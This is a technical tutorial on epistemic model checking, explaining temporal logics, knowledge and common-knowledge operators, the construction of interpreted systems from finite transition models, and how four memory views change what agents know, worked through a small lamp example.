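# Model checking what agents know over time: interpreted systems, runs and the knowledge operator

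## Background: transition systems, temporal logic and knowledge

Model checking automatically checks whether a system has a property that its designers want. The user supplies a formula that expresses the property in a formal logic, and a finite model of the system that lists its possible states and the steps it can take from each. An algorithm then searches the model to check whether the formula holds. If it doesn't, the algorithm can usually produce a counterexample, a history of the system in which the property fails, so that the designer can see where the fault lies. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for making this a working technique for hardware and software engineers.

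The properties are usually about time, for instance that a lift never moves with its doors open. Epistemic model checking (from the Greek word for knowledge) adds properties about what the parts of the system know. Designers have long reasoned in these terms. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a typical example in which the sender of a data packet receives an acknowledgement, so it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Formal proofs about protocols traditionally left out the word "know", but an epistemic model checker checks the statement about knowledge itself. The parts that know things are called agents, and an agent can be a person, a robot or a program. The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), counts even wires and message buffers as agents.

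Theorem proving is the older alternative, in which the user describes the system by axioms and tries to derive the property from them. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* calls model checking algorithmic verification and theorem proving deductive verification, and regards their strengths as complementary. A proof can cover infinitely many systems at once, since it holds for all those that satisfy the axioms, but a person or a program has to find it. A model checker needs no ingenuity from its user, but its answer holds only for the model it received. That model can also be enormous. Engineers write it as a short program over a set of variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the "state explosion problem". Thirty yes-or-no variables already allow more than a billion states.

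### Temporal logic

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that links each state to the states that can follow it. If every state has at least one successor, each possible history of the system, called a run, is an infinite sequence of states, one for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Temporal logic takes the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\rightarrow$) and adds operators for time. Suppose that a sender transmits messages to a receiver over a channel that sometimes loses them. Four operators describe what happens along a single run:

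- $X\,p$ ("next"): $p$ holds one step later. $X\,\text{received}$ means that a message arrives at the next step.
- $F\,p$ ("finally"): $p$ holds now or at some later time. $F\,\text{received}$ means that a message arrives sooner or later.
- $G\,p$ ("globally"): $p$ holds now and at every later time. $G\,\neg\text{crashed}$ means that the system never crashes from now on.
- $p\,U\,q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or at some later time, and $p$ holds at every moment before that. $\text{waiting}\;U\;\text{received}$ means that the receiver waits until a message arrives, and that one does arrive.

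Two of these would be enough, since $F\,p$ is shorthand for $\text{true}\;U\;p$, and $G\,p$ for $\neg F \neg p$.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only these operators, and a model satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. The formula $G(\text{sent} \rightarrow F\,\text{received})$ requires that every message sent eventually be received. It fails for the lossy channel, where a counterexample is a run in which a message is sent and the channel loses every copy. A model checker can print this infinite run as a finite stretch followed by a loop.

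LTL cannot express properties about what could happen next. Computation tree logic (CTL) has two path quantifiers, $A$ ("on every run that continues from here") and $E$ ("on at least one run that continues from here"). In CTL, a quantifier must directly precede each temporal operator. The formula $AG\,EF\,\text{idle}$ means that, whatever has happened so far, the system can still return to its idle state. A system can satisfy this formula even if it has runs on which it never goes idle again.

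CTL\* removes CTL's restriction on where path quantifiers can appear, so it contains both LTL and CTL. It can also express properties that neither of them can, such as $E\,GF\,\text{lost}$, which means that on some run the channel loses messages infinitely often.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible situation

We can extend such a language with the formula $K_a p$, which means "agent $a$ knows that $p$". In the usual interpretation, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation that its information does not rule out.

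*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) explains this with a job interview. Alice and Bob are to meet in a coffeehouse at noon, and the traffic is unpredictable. Ten minutes before noon, each knows whether they will be on time themselves but has no news of the other. There are four possible situations: both will be on time, only Alice, only Bob, or neither. Suppose both will be. Alice's information leaves two situations open, "both" and "only Alice". She is on time in each, so she knows that she will be on time. Bob is on time in only one, so she does not know whether he will be.

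Knowledge about knowledge needs no new definitions. Bob's information leaves open two possibilities, "both" and "only Bob". Alice knows in the first that she will be on time, and in the second that she will be late. So Bob knows that Alice knows whether she will be on time, though he does not know whether she will be. In symbols, "Alice knows whether $p$" is $K_a p \vee K_a \neg p$, and "Alice considers $p$ possible" is $\neg K_a \neg p$.

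Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, because the actual situation is always among those left open. An agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real person or program manages. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) state explicitly in *What Can Machines Know?* that this is an external notion, which designers use to reason about a system. A component need not be able to answer questions based on what it "knows" in this sense. Whether $K_a p$ holds depends on the information that reaches agent $a$, not on its computing power. The agent may fail to work out $p$ even when $K_a p$ is true, but if $K_a p$ is false, no amount of computation would let it do so.

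In a system that runs through time, the situations are moments in its possible histories. Which of these moments an agent considers possible depends partly on how much it remembers. Adding knowledge operators to LTL, CTL and CTL\* gives LTLK, CTLK and CTL\*K. The sender's reason for discarding its packet can then be written as $G(\text{acknowledged} \rightarrow K_S\,\text{received})$, where $S$ is the sender.

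### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

Groups complicate matters. Fagin and Halpern's textbook takes traffic lights as its example. Suppose that every driver knows that red means stop and green means go, and that every driver obeys. A driver who knows only the rules still has reason to worry at a green light, because for all she knows some other driver has never learned them. She needs to know that the others know. For some purposes even that is too little, and the group needs the whole endless series: everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact for which the entire series holds is common knowledge. Logicians write $E_G\,p$ for "everyone in group $G$ knows $p$" and $C_G\,p$ for "$p$ is common knowledge in $G$", so that $C_G\,p$ amounts to the infinite conjunction

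$$E_G\,p \;\wedge\; E_G E_G\,p \;\wedge\; E_G E_G E_G\,p \;\wedge\; \dots$$

Halpern and Moses analyse a puzzle in which the extra levels make a practical difference. In a group of children, exactly two, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees every forehead except its own, so every child sees mud and knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice considers it possible that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. So Alice does not know that Bob knows that at least one child is muddy.

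Now their father announces to the whole group that at least one child is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy themselves. The first time, they all answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was the muddy one, and answered yes. So she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. With $k$ muddy children, the muddy children first answer yes at the $k$-th question. Without the announcement they would never answer yes, even though for $k$ greater than 1 every child already knew that at least one was muddy. The announcement changed what the children knew about one another's knowledge, but only because the father made it publicly. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

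Public announcements are hard to make in a computer network. Halpern and Moses consider two generals who will attack only if each is sure that the other will attack too, and who communicate through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general's proposal arrives, but he does not know that it has. The second sends an acknowledgement, but does not know whether it arrives. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other knows, so no finite number of messages produces common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot produce common knowledge in a system where delivery is not guaranteed.

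### How hard a problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them as the input grows. In model checking, the input is the model and the formula.

PTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. CTL model checking is in PTIME if the input lists the model's states one by one. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes between the two. Its first level includes questions of the form "is there an $x$ that works?", where any one $x$ can be checked in polynomial time. The second level includes questions of the form "is there an $x$ that works against every $y$?", and each further level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

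A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, but it is more manageable in practice than this suggests. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, point out that the exponential growth in running time comes from the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the time is linear in the size of the model, and in practice formulas are short and models are huge. It is therefore useful to check which part of the input causes the growth in any such result.

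Complexity far above PSPACE is measured in towers of exponentials. For input size $n$, a tower of height one is $2^n$, a tower of height two is $2^{2^n}$, and so on. For $n = 2$, the first three values are 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fourth has 19,729 digits. The class $k$-EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable in memory bounded by a tower of height $k$ over a polynomial in the input size, and 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE. A decidable problem is non-elementary if no fixed $k$ is enough for all its inputs. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always stops with the right answer. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program halts.

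### Origins

The logic of knowledge began in philosophy. Georg Henrik von Wright worked on it in the early 1950s, and Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* of 1962 was the first book on the subject. Philosophers argued mainly over which axioms hold for knowledge, and tended to consider one knower at a time. David Lewis was the first to study common knowledge, in his account of social conventions.

In the 1980s, computer scientists asked what it could mean for a machine to know something. The view then current in artificial intelligence was that a machine knows a fact if its memory encodes the fact as a sentence, or encodes other sentences from which the fact follows. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) instead analysed knowledge by how the machine's state relates to the state of its environment over time. On that account, a thermostat can carry knowledge without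 containing any sentences. *Distributed Processes and the Logic of Knowledge* (Parikh and Ramanujam, 1985) connected the logic with communicating processes. Halpern and Moses had presented their own framework at a conference in 1984.

Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, credit these three groups with independently developing the "interpreted system", a set of runs in which each agent has a definite state of information at each moment. "Independently" may be a little strong, since Parikh and Ramanujam cite the 1984 conference paper, and Halpern and Moses acknowledge suggestions from Rosenschein and from Cynthia Dwork. The 1995 textbook then made the framework standard.

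Researchers first used logics of knowledge and time to verify systems by theorem proving. They described a system in axioms and tried to derive its specification from them. Few people used this approach on concrete systems, in part, as Lomuscio and Penczek write, because some of the logics are so complex. Halpern and Vardi proposed a different method in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991). As Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi restate it in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (1994), the idea is to represent what an agent knows by a suitable semantic model, instead of storing it as a collection of formulas and asking what is provable from them.

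Checking formulas in a given model, rather than proving them as theorems, has a strong computational justification. Evaluating a formula about knowledge in a given finite model of possible situations takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it holds in every model, as a theorem prover must, is PSPACE-complete with two or more agents. Adding time makes the problem harder, and *What Can Machines Know?* mentions Halpern and Vardi's result that assuming agents never forget drastically affects the complexity.

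The argument is weaker than it looks for systems that run through time, because their situations no longer form a short list. An agent that remembers all its observations can be in infinitely many states of information, even if the system has only a few states. The first study of model checking for knowledge and time that Lomuscio and Penczek know of dealt with such agents, which are said to have perfect recall. In that 1999 study, Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov found that the problem is decidable but non-elementary, and becomes undecidable once the language includes common knowledge.

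## From a finite transition model to an interpreted system of runs

Formulas about knowledge and time are true or false in an interpreted system. A program cannot read in an interpreted system because its runs are infinite, so a model checker takes a finite transition model as input. A fixed construction determines which interpreted system the model represents. The version given here follows *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013). The optional fairness conditions come from Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, which calls the model an "environment".

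### The transition model

A transition model for agents $1, \dots, n$ is a tuple

$$M = (S, I, \rightarrow, O_1, \dots, O_n, \pi)$$

with these components:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, and $I \subseteq S$ contains the initial ones.
- $\rightarrow$ is the transition relation. $s \rightarrow t$ means that $t$ can follow $s$, and every state must have at least one successor.
- $O_i$ is the observation function of agent $i$. It gives the observation $O_i(s)$ that the agent makes when the system is in state $s$.
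- $\pi$ is the labelling. $\pi(s)$ is the set of atomic facts that are true in $s$.

Users who write the model as a program rarely define these functions explicitly. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) explains that in the model checker MCK, an agent observes the values of the variables that the program makes visible to it.

The running example is a small machine with a lamp. In its initial state $s_0$, the lamp is dark. When the machine starts, a fault may occur and turn the lamp red; otherwise the lamp stays dark. One step later, the lamp turns green in either case and stays green forever. Agent 1 sees the colour of the lamp. Agent 2 sees only whether the lamp is green. The fact $p$ means "a fault has occurred" and $q$ means "the machine has started".

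| State | Successors | Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | True facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ (initial) | $a_1$, $b_1$ | dark | not green | none |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | red | not green | $p$, $q$ |
| $a_2$ | $a_2$ | green | green | $p$, $q$ |
| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | dark | not green | $q$ |
| $b_2$ | $b_2$ | green | green | $q$ |

States $a_2$ and $b_2$ look the same to both agents, and nothing that happens later distinguishes them. They are separate only because $\pi$ attaches facts to states. Whether a fault has occurred is a fact about the past, so the current state must record it.

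### Infinite paths and fairness

An initialised infinite path is a sequence of states $\rho(0), \rho(1), \rho(2), \dots$ that begins in $I$ and follows the transition relation at every step. The machine has two, $s_0 a_1 a_2 a_2 a_2 \dots$ and $s_0 b_1 b_2 b_2 b_2 \dots$

Every state needs a successor because time never ends in this framework. If $a_2$ had no loop, the path through $a_1$ would stop at time 2, so no infinite path would contain $a_1$ and the fault would disappear from the system. Fagin and colleagues recommend treating a system that stops as one that stays in its last state, which is what the loops on $a_2$ and $b_2$ do. They let time be infinite because a modeller often cannot say in advance how long a system will run. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, it is not clear at the outset how many rounds of questions the children will need.

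The transition relation determines which steps are possible, but it cannot require that a possible step eventually happen. Suppose we add a loop to $s_0$, so that the machine can wait before it starts. One infinite path then stays in $s_0$ forever. If we are sure that someone will eventually start the machine, we can exclude this path with a fairness condition, a finite list of nonempty sets of states. A path is fair if it visits every set on the list infinitely often. Automata theorists call this a generalised Büchi condition. With the single set $\{a_2, b_2\}$, the path on which the machine waits forever is unfair, but a path on which it waits for a million steps and then starts is fair.

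Fairness conditions can remove more runs than the designer intended. If we impose $\{a_2\}$ on the original machine, only the path through $a_1$ is fair, so no fair path reaches $b_1$ even though the transitions still lead there. Since an agent's knowledge depends only on the runs in the system, both agents would then know from the beginning that a fault was coming. In the lecture slides *Knowledge-Based Programs*, van der Meyden calls a condition "nonexcluding" if every finite stretch of behaviour the system can produce is the beginning of some permitted run. The set $\{a_2, b_2\}$ meets this definition on the machine that can wait, but $\{a_2\}$ does not meet it on the original machine. From here on, the lamp example has no loop on $s_0$ and no fairness condition, so both of its paths count as fair.

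### From paths to runs

A path describes what happens to the system, but not what information each agent has at each time. A run contains both. At time $m$, a run $r$ has the global state

$$r(m) = (r_e(m), r_1(m), \dots, r_n(m)),$$

where $r_i(m)$ is the local state of agent $i$, meaning all the information that the agent has at that time, and $r_e(m)$ is the state of the environment, which Fagin and colleagues describe as "everything else that is relevant". A pair $(r,m)$ of a run and a time is a point.

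Here the environment's state is simply the current state of $M$. The agents' local states depend on how much they remember, and a rule called a view settles this. For a path $\rho$, the four standard views give agent $i$ these local states at time $m$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho_i^{\mathrm{obs}}(m) &= O_i(\rho(m)) \\
\rho_i^{\mathrm{clk}}(m) &= (m,\, O_i(\rho(m))) \\
\rho_i^{\mathrm{spr}}(m) &= O_i(\rho(0))\, O_i(\rho(1)) \dots O_i(\rho(m)) \\
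\rho_i^{\mathrm{apr}}(m) &= \mathit{reduce}(\rho_i^{\mathrm{spr}}(m))
\end{aligned}$$

Under the observational view (obs), an agent has only its current observation. The clock view (clk) adds the time. Under synchronous perfect recall (spr), the agent has the full sequence of its observations, one for each time step, so it can count the steps that have passed. Under asynchronous perfect recall (apr), the function $\mathit{reduce}$ replaces each block of identical consecutive observations with a single copy, so $xxyyxxx$ becomes $xyx$. The agent remembers that it observed $x$, then $y$, then $x$ again, but not how long each observation lasted. Agents with a limited memory, for example of their last five observations, fall between obs and spr.

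The construction of the interpreted system now takes four steps:

1. Take a fair initialised path $\rho$ of $M$.
2. Compute every agent's local state at every time by the chosen view $V$. Together with the states on the path, these local states form a run $\rho^V$.
3. Do the same for all other fair initialised paths, and collect the runs in a set $R^V(M)$.
4. Label each point with the facts that $\pi$ assigns to its current model state.

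The result is the interpreted system $I^V(M) = (R^V(M), \pi)$.

### What the four views do to the lamp example

Let $r_A$ be the run through $a_1$ and $r_B$ the run through $b_1$. Writing D for dark, R for red and G for green, agent 1 has the following local states:

| View | Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs | $r_A$ | D | R | G | G |
| obs | $r_B$ | D | D | G | G |
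| clk | $r_A$ | (0, D) | (1, R) | (2, G) | (3, G) |
| clk | $r_B$ | (0, D) | (1, D) | (2, G) | (3, G) |
| spr | $r_A$ | D | DR | DRG | DRGG |
| spr | $r_B$ | D | DD | DDG | DDGG |
| apr | $r_A$ | D | DR | DRG | DRG |
| apr | $r_B$ | D | D | DG | DG |

An agent cannot tell two points apart if it has the same local state at both. Under obs, all points with a green lamp look the same to agent 1, whatever the run or time. Under clk, the agent can tell time 2 from time 3, but at each of these times it cannot tell $r_A$ from $r_B$. Under apr, the agent remembers whether the lamp was ever red, but it doesn't know how long the lamp has been green. Under spr, agent 1 can tell all points apart except the two at time 0, because nothing has happened yet.

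A clock and a memory also give agent 1 different information in $r_B$, where the lamp is dark at times 0 and 1. With a clock, agent 1 can tell these times apart, and a dark lamp at time 1 also rules out the run with the fault. With asynchronous perfect recall, agent 1 has the local state D at both times and can't tell whether the machine has started. In general, spr makes at least as many distinctions as any other view and obs makes the fewest, while neither clk nor apr makes all the distinctions that the other does.

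One model therefore yields four interpreted systems. They have the same paths and facts but group the points differently for the agents, and knowledge depends on this grouping. But more memory does not always help. Agent 2 observes "not green", "not green", "green", "green" and so on in both runs, so at each time its local state is the same in $r_A$ and $r_B$ under all four views.

Perfect recall can also be defined for an interpreted system without reference to how the system was built. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* says that an agent has perfect recall if, whenever it cannot tell two points apart, it has gone through the same sequence of local states on the way to both (ignoring consecutive repetitions). Under obs and clk, agent 1 fails this test at time 2 because its local state is the same in both runs then but differed at time 1.

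### Why the result is infinite

Each run is infinite, since it assigns a global state to every natural number. A model can also have infinitely many runs. The lamp example has only two, but a loop on $s_0$ would add runs for every possible waiting time. If a model allows a transition to either of two states at every step, it has a run for every infinite sequence of choices.

The number of local states depends on the view. Under obs it is finite, because an agent has at most one local state for each value of $O_i$. Agent 1 has three. Under clk and spr the number is infinite, because the local state at time $m$ determines $m$. Under apr, agent 1 has only four local states (D, DR, DRG and DG), but it would have infinitely many if the lamp could alternate between red and green forever. An algorithm for clk, spr or apr therefore cannot in general list all the local states.

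### Agents with actions and protocols

The textbook by Fagin and colleagues builds the same kind of system from the behaviour of its agents. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, and a protocol that assigns to each local state a nonempty set of actions the agent may take there. The environment also has a protocol. At each step, every agent and the environment choose an action their protocols allow, and this joint action determines the next global state. Halpern and Moses (2003) restate the definition in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*. They combine the agents' protocols with a "context", which consists of the environment's protocol, the initial global states, the effects of joint actions, and a set of admissible runs. The set of admissible runs has the same purpose as a fairness condition, and could for instance contain only the runs in which every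 message eventually arrives. It can be any set of runs, so it is more general than a finite list of sets of states, but a model checker needs a finite description.

MCMAS, an open-source model checker, uses a finite version of this presentation. Each agent has finitely many local states and its own transition function, which computes the agent's next local state from its current one and the joint action (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015).

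The textbook's bit-transmission problem shows how to turn such a description into a transition model. A sender must communicate a bit, 0 or 1, over a line that can lose messages in either direction. The sender transmits the bit at every step until it receives an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement at every step forever. The sender's local state is the bit $k$, or $(k, \mathrm{ack})$ once an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state is $\lambda$ until it receives the bit, and $k$ afterwards. In the textbook, the environment's state also records everything the two have done so far, so there are infinitely many global states. If we drop this record, twelve combinations of local states remain, of which the system can reach only six: $(k, \lambda)$, $(k, k)$ and $((k, \mathrm{ack}), k)$ for each value of $k$.

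These six reachable global states form the set $S$ of a transition model. We put $s \rightarrow t$ if some joint action that the protocols allow leads from $s$ to $t$, and let $O_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s local state in $s$. We keep the same initial states and facts. Every state has a successor because a protocol always allows at least one action. We can add a fairness condition with the set $\{((0,\mathrm{ack}),0),\, ((1,\mathrm{ack}),1)\}$ to exclude runs in which the sender never receives an acknowledgement because the line keeps losing messages. The translation discards the actions. If a formula mentions them, the state must record the latest joint action, as Halpern and Moses assume in their contexts.

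To go in the other direction, we let the environment make all the choices. Its local states are the states of $M$, its actions are choices of the next state, and its protocol allows it to choose any successor of the current state. The other agents have a single action, "do nothing", and when the environment moves to $t$, agent $i$'s local state becomes $O_i(t)$. In the lamp example, the environment chooses between $a_1$ and $b_1$ at the first step, and if it chooses $a_1$, agent 1's local state becomes "red". This translation preserves all formulas about knowledge and time. MCMAS can also check formulas about what agents can bring about by their actions, but the translation does not preserve these because the agents no longer have any choices.

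The two traditions use the term "local state" somewhat differently. In the textbook, a local state includes everything an agent has access to, including its memories, and there may be infinitely many local states. In MCMAS, a local state comes from a finite set and corresponds to an observation $O_i(s)$. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi therefore call their semantics observational, and note that a modeller can still encode a bounded memory in the local states.

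Observation functions are more convenient when what an agent can see changes over time. If an agent has permission to read a variable only in some states, $O_i$ can return the variable's value in those states and a blank in the others. In *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2013) use agents with a fixed set of local variables, so they instead give the agent one local variable that records whether it has permission and another that holds a copy of the value while the permission lasts.

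### Kripke structures with equivalence relations

Papers on complexity often omit observations and specify directly which states each agent can tell apart. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) uses a Kripke structure, which has states, transitions and a labelling as before, but an equivalence relation $\sim_i$ for each agent $i$ in place of $O_i$. This relation divides the states into classes, and the agent cannot distinguish states in the same class. In the lamp example, agent 1's classes are $\{s_0, b_1\}$, $\{a_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_2\}$, and agent 2's are $\{s_0, a_1, b_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_2\}$.

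Given observation functions, we define $s \sim_i t$ to mean $O_i(s) = O_i(t)$. Given equivalence relations, we let $O_i(s)$ be the class that contains $s$. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same idea to turn Kripke structures back into sets of global states, with equivalence classes as the agents' local states. Nothing is lost in either direction, because all that matters is which states share an observation, not whether it is named "dark" or "$\{s_0, b_1\}$".

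The 2024 paper also defines the views by comparing histories, which are finite initial parts of paths, instead of local states. Two histories are indistinguishable under clk if they have the same length and end in equivalent states. Under spr, they must have the same length and be equivalent at every position. Under apr, their sequences of classes must agree after repetitions are merged. In each case, two histories are indistinguishable exactly when the agent has the same local state at the end of both.

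The paper allows only one initial state. To handle several, we add a new initial state with transitions to all the old ones, give it an observation that occurs nowhere else, and check $AX\,\varphi$ instead of $\varphi$.

An interpreted system is a Kripke structure, as noted in the textbook, but its elements are points and there are infinitely many of them. Under obs, an agent's local state depends only on the current model state, so the finite structure on states can replace the infinite one on points, provided that states occurring on no fair initialised path are first removed. Suppose that the lamp model also contained an unreachable state in which the lamp was dark and $p$ was true. Keeping that state would force agent 1 to consider a fault possible whenever the lamp was dark. Under the other views, the finite structure is not enough even after such states are removed. For example, states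 $s_0$ and $b_1$ are equivalent for agent 1, but with a clock it can tell the points $(r_B, 0)$ and $(r_B, 1)$ apart.

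## What it means for an agent to know something at a point

Whether an agent knows something at a point depends on which other points it cannot tell apart from that one. Write $(r,m) \sim_i (r',m')$ if agent $i$ has the same local state at both points, so that $r_i(m) = r'_i(m')$. With $\models$ for "makes true", the clause for knowledge in an interpreted system $I$ is

$$I,(r,m) \models K_i\varphi \quad\text{if}\quad I,(r',m') \models \varphi \;\text{ for all points } (r',m') \text{ of } I \text{ with } (r,m) \sim_i (r',m').$$

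The temporal operators are evaluated along a single run, but $K_i$ ranges over points in other runs as well. Those points may also be at other times, because an agent without a clock may have the same local state at two different times.

The order of $F$ and $K_1$ matters. In the lamp example, $F K_1 p$ is true at $(r_A,0)$, since agent 1 will see the red lamp one step later and then know that a fault has occurred. But $K_1 F p$ is false there, because at time 0 agent 1 cannot tell $r_A$ from $r_B$, and no fault ever occurs in $r_B$.

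### Two formulas that separate the four views

In the lamp example, we can ask whether agent 1 knows at $(r_B,1)$ that the machine has started, and whether it knows at $(r_A,2)$, when the lamp has turned from red to green, that a fault has occurred. To answer each question, we list the points at which agent 1 has the same local state as at the given point and check whether the fact holds at all of them.

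| View | Same local state as $(r_B,1)$ | $K_1 q$ at $(r_B,1)$ | Same local state as $(r_A,2)$ | $K_1 p$ at $(r_A,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obs | $(r_A,0)$, $(r_B,0)$, $(r_B,1)$ | false | all points of both runs from time 2 on | false |
| clk | $(r_B,1)$ only | true | $(r_A,2)$, $(r_B,2)$ | false |
| spr | $(r_B,1)$ only | true | $(r_A,2)$ only | true |
| apr | $(r_A,0)$, $(r_B,0)$, $(r_B,1)$ | false | all points of $r_A$ from time 2 on | true |

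Each view gives a different pair of answers, so these two formulas distinguish all four views. Agent 1 must notice that a step has passed to know at $(r_B,1)$ that the machine has started, and a clock is enough for that. It must remember the red lamp to know at $(r_A,2)$ that a fault has occurred, and asynchronous perfect recall is enough for that.

An agent makes more distinctions under spr than under the other views, so it knows at least as many facts about the machine. But knowledge of its own ignorance can hold under another view and fail under spr. At $(r_A,2)$ under obs, agent 1 knows that it does not know $p$. Under spr it knows $p$, so $K_1 \neg K_1 p$ is false.

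The same method works for nested knowledge operators. Under spr, agent 2 has the same local state at $(r_A,2)$ and $(r_B,2)$. Agent 1 knows $p$ at $(r_A,2)$, where it remembers a red lamp, and knows $\neg p$ at $(r_B,2)$, where it remembers a dark lamp. So at $(r_A,2)$ the formula $K_2(K_1 p \vee K_1 \neg p)$ is true, but $K_2 K_1 p$ is false. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows whether there was a fault, but does not know which answer agent 1 has.

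### Why this kind of knowledge obeys S5

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation. Every point is related to itself, the relation is symmetric, and two points related to a third are related to each other. The main properties of knowledge follow:

- **Truth:** $K_i\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. The actual point is among the points that the agent cannot rule out, so $\varphi$ is true there.
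- **Closure under consequence:** $K_i\varphi \wedge K_i(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow K_i\psi$. If $\varphi$ and $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ both hold at all the points in question, so does $\psi$.
- **Positive introspection:** $K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i K_i\varphi$. At any point that the agent cannot tell from the actual one, it considers exactly the same points possible. If it knows $\varphi$ here, it knows $\varphi$ at all of them.
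- **Negative introspection:** $\neg K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i \neg K_i\varphi$. For the same reason, if the agent fails to know $\varphi$ here, it fails to know $\varphi$ at all of them.

There is also a rule that if $\varphi$ is true at every point of the system, then so is $K_i\varphi$. Logicians call the logic with these principles S5. It is complete, which means that if a formula built from facts, ordinary connectives and the operators $K_i$ is true at every point of every interpreted system, then it has a proof from these principles and ordinary propositional logic.

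The two introspection principles are more contentious for people, who can be wrong about what they know. Here they mean only that the truth of $K_i\varphi$ depends solely on the agent's local state.

### Common knowledge as reachability

Nobody can check the infinite conjunction $E_G\varphi \wedge E_G E_G\varphi \wedge \dots$ one term at a time, but there is an equivalent definition that uses chains of points. $C_G\varphi$ holds at $(r,m)$ if $\varphi$ holds at the end of every finite chain

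$$(r,m) = (r_0,m_0) \sim_{i_1} (r_1,m_1) \sim_{i_2} \dots \sim_{i_k} (r_k,m_k)$$

in which all the agents $i_1, \dots, i_k$ belong to $G$. The definitions agree because $E_G\varphi$ is true exactly when $\varphi$ holds at the end of every chain of one step, $E_G E_G\varphi$ when it holds at the end of every chain of two steps, and so on. In the muddy children puzzle, two steps, one for Alice and one for Bob, lead from the actual situation to one in which nobody is muddy.

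Let $G$ contain both agents of the lamp example. Under clk and spr, it is common knowledge in $G$ at time 1 that the machine has started ($q$). Local states include or determine the time, so no chain leaves time 1, and $q$ is true there in both runs. Under obs and apr, $q$ is not common knowledge at time 1, because agent 2 has seen nothing change and cannot distinguish time 1 from time 0, where $q$ is false.

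In this example, agent 1's local state always determines agent 2's, so chains never reach beyond the points that agent 2 considers possible. Common knowledge is therefore the same as what agent 2 knows. Halpern and Moses define the opposite notion, distributed knowledge, as what a group would know if its members pooled their information. It requires $\varphi$ to be true only at the points that no member can tell apart from the actual one. Here, distributed knowledge is the same as what agent 1 knows.

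Reachability by a chain is also an equivalence relation, so $C_G$ obeys S5 too. As Halpern and Moses point out, it follows that a fact can become common knowledge only if the local states of all members of the group change at the same moment. If one member's local state stayed the same, a single step would link the new point to the old one, and $C_G\varphi$ would have the same truth value at both. In the lamp example under obs and apr, $q$ becomes common knowledge at time 2, when both agents see the lamp turn green. Under clk and spr, it becomes common knowledge at time 1 because every tick of the clock changes both local states.

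Practical networks can rarely guarantee such simultaneous changes, so, strictly speaking, common knowledge often cannot arise in them. Economists and computer scientists call this the Halpern–Moses paradox. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition of common knowledge that allows existing analyses to carry over to settings where the standard kind does not arise.

### How knowledge changes from one moment to the next

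An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. At time 0 of the lamp example under spr, agent 1 knows that the machine has not started. It does not know this at time 1, because it is no longer true. Knowledge of ignorance can also disappear: Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, notes that "I know that I don't know $p$" must go when the agent learns $p$. So $K_i\varphi \rightarrow X K_i\varphi$ is not a law of perfect recall. The correct principle concerns what the agent knows about the next moment:

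$$K_i X\varphi \rightarrow X K_i\varphi.$$

In every system with synchrony and perfect recall, if an agent knows that $\varphi$ will be true at the next step, then at the next step it knows $\varphi$. Suppose $K_i X\varphi$ is true at $(r,m)$, and take any point that agent $i$ cannot tell from $(r,m+1)$. Since the agent knows the time, this point has the form $(r',m+1)$. Since it remembers its earlier local state, it could not tell $(r',m)$ from $(r,m)$ either. So $X\varphi$ was true at $(r',m)$, and $\varphi$ is true at $(r',m+1)$.

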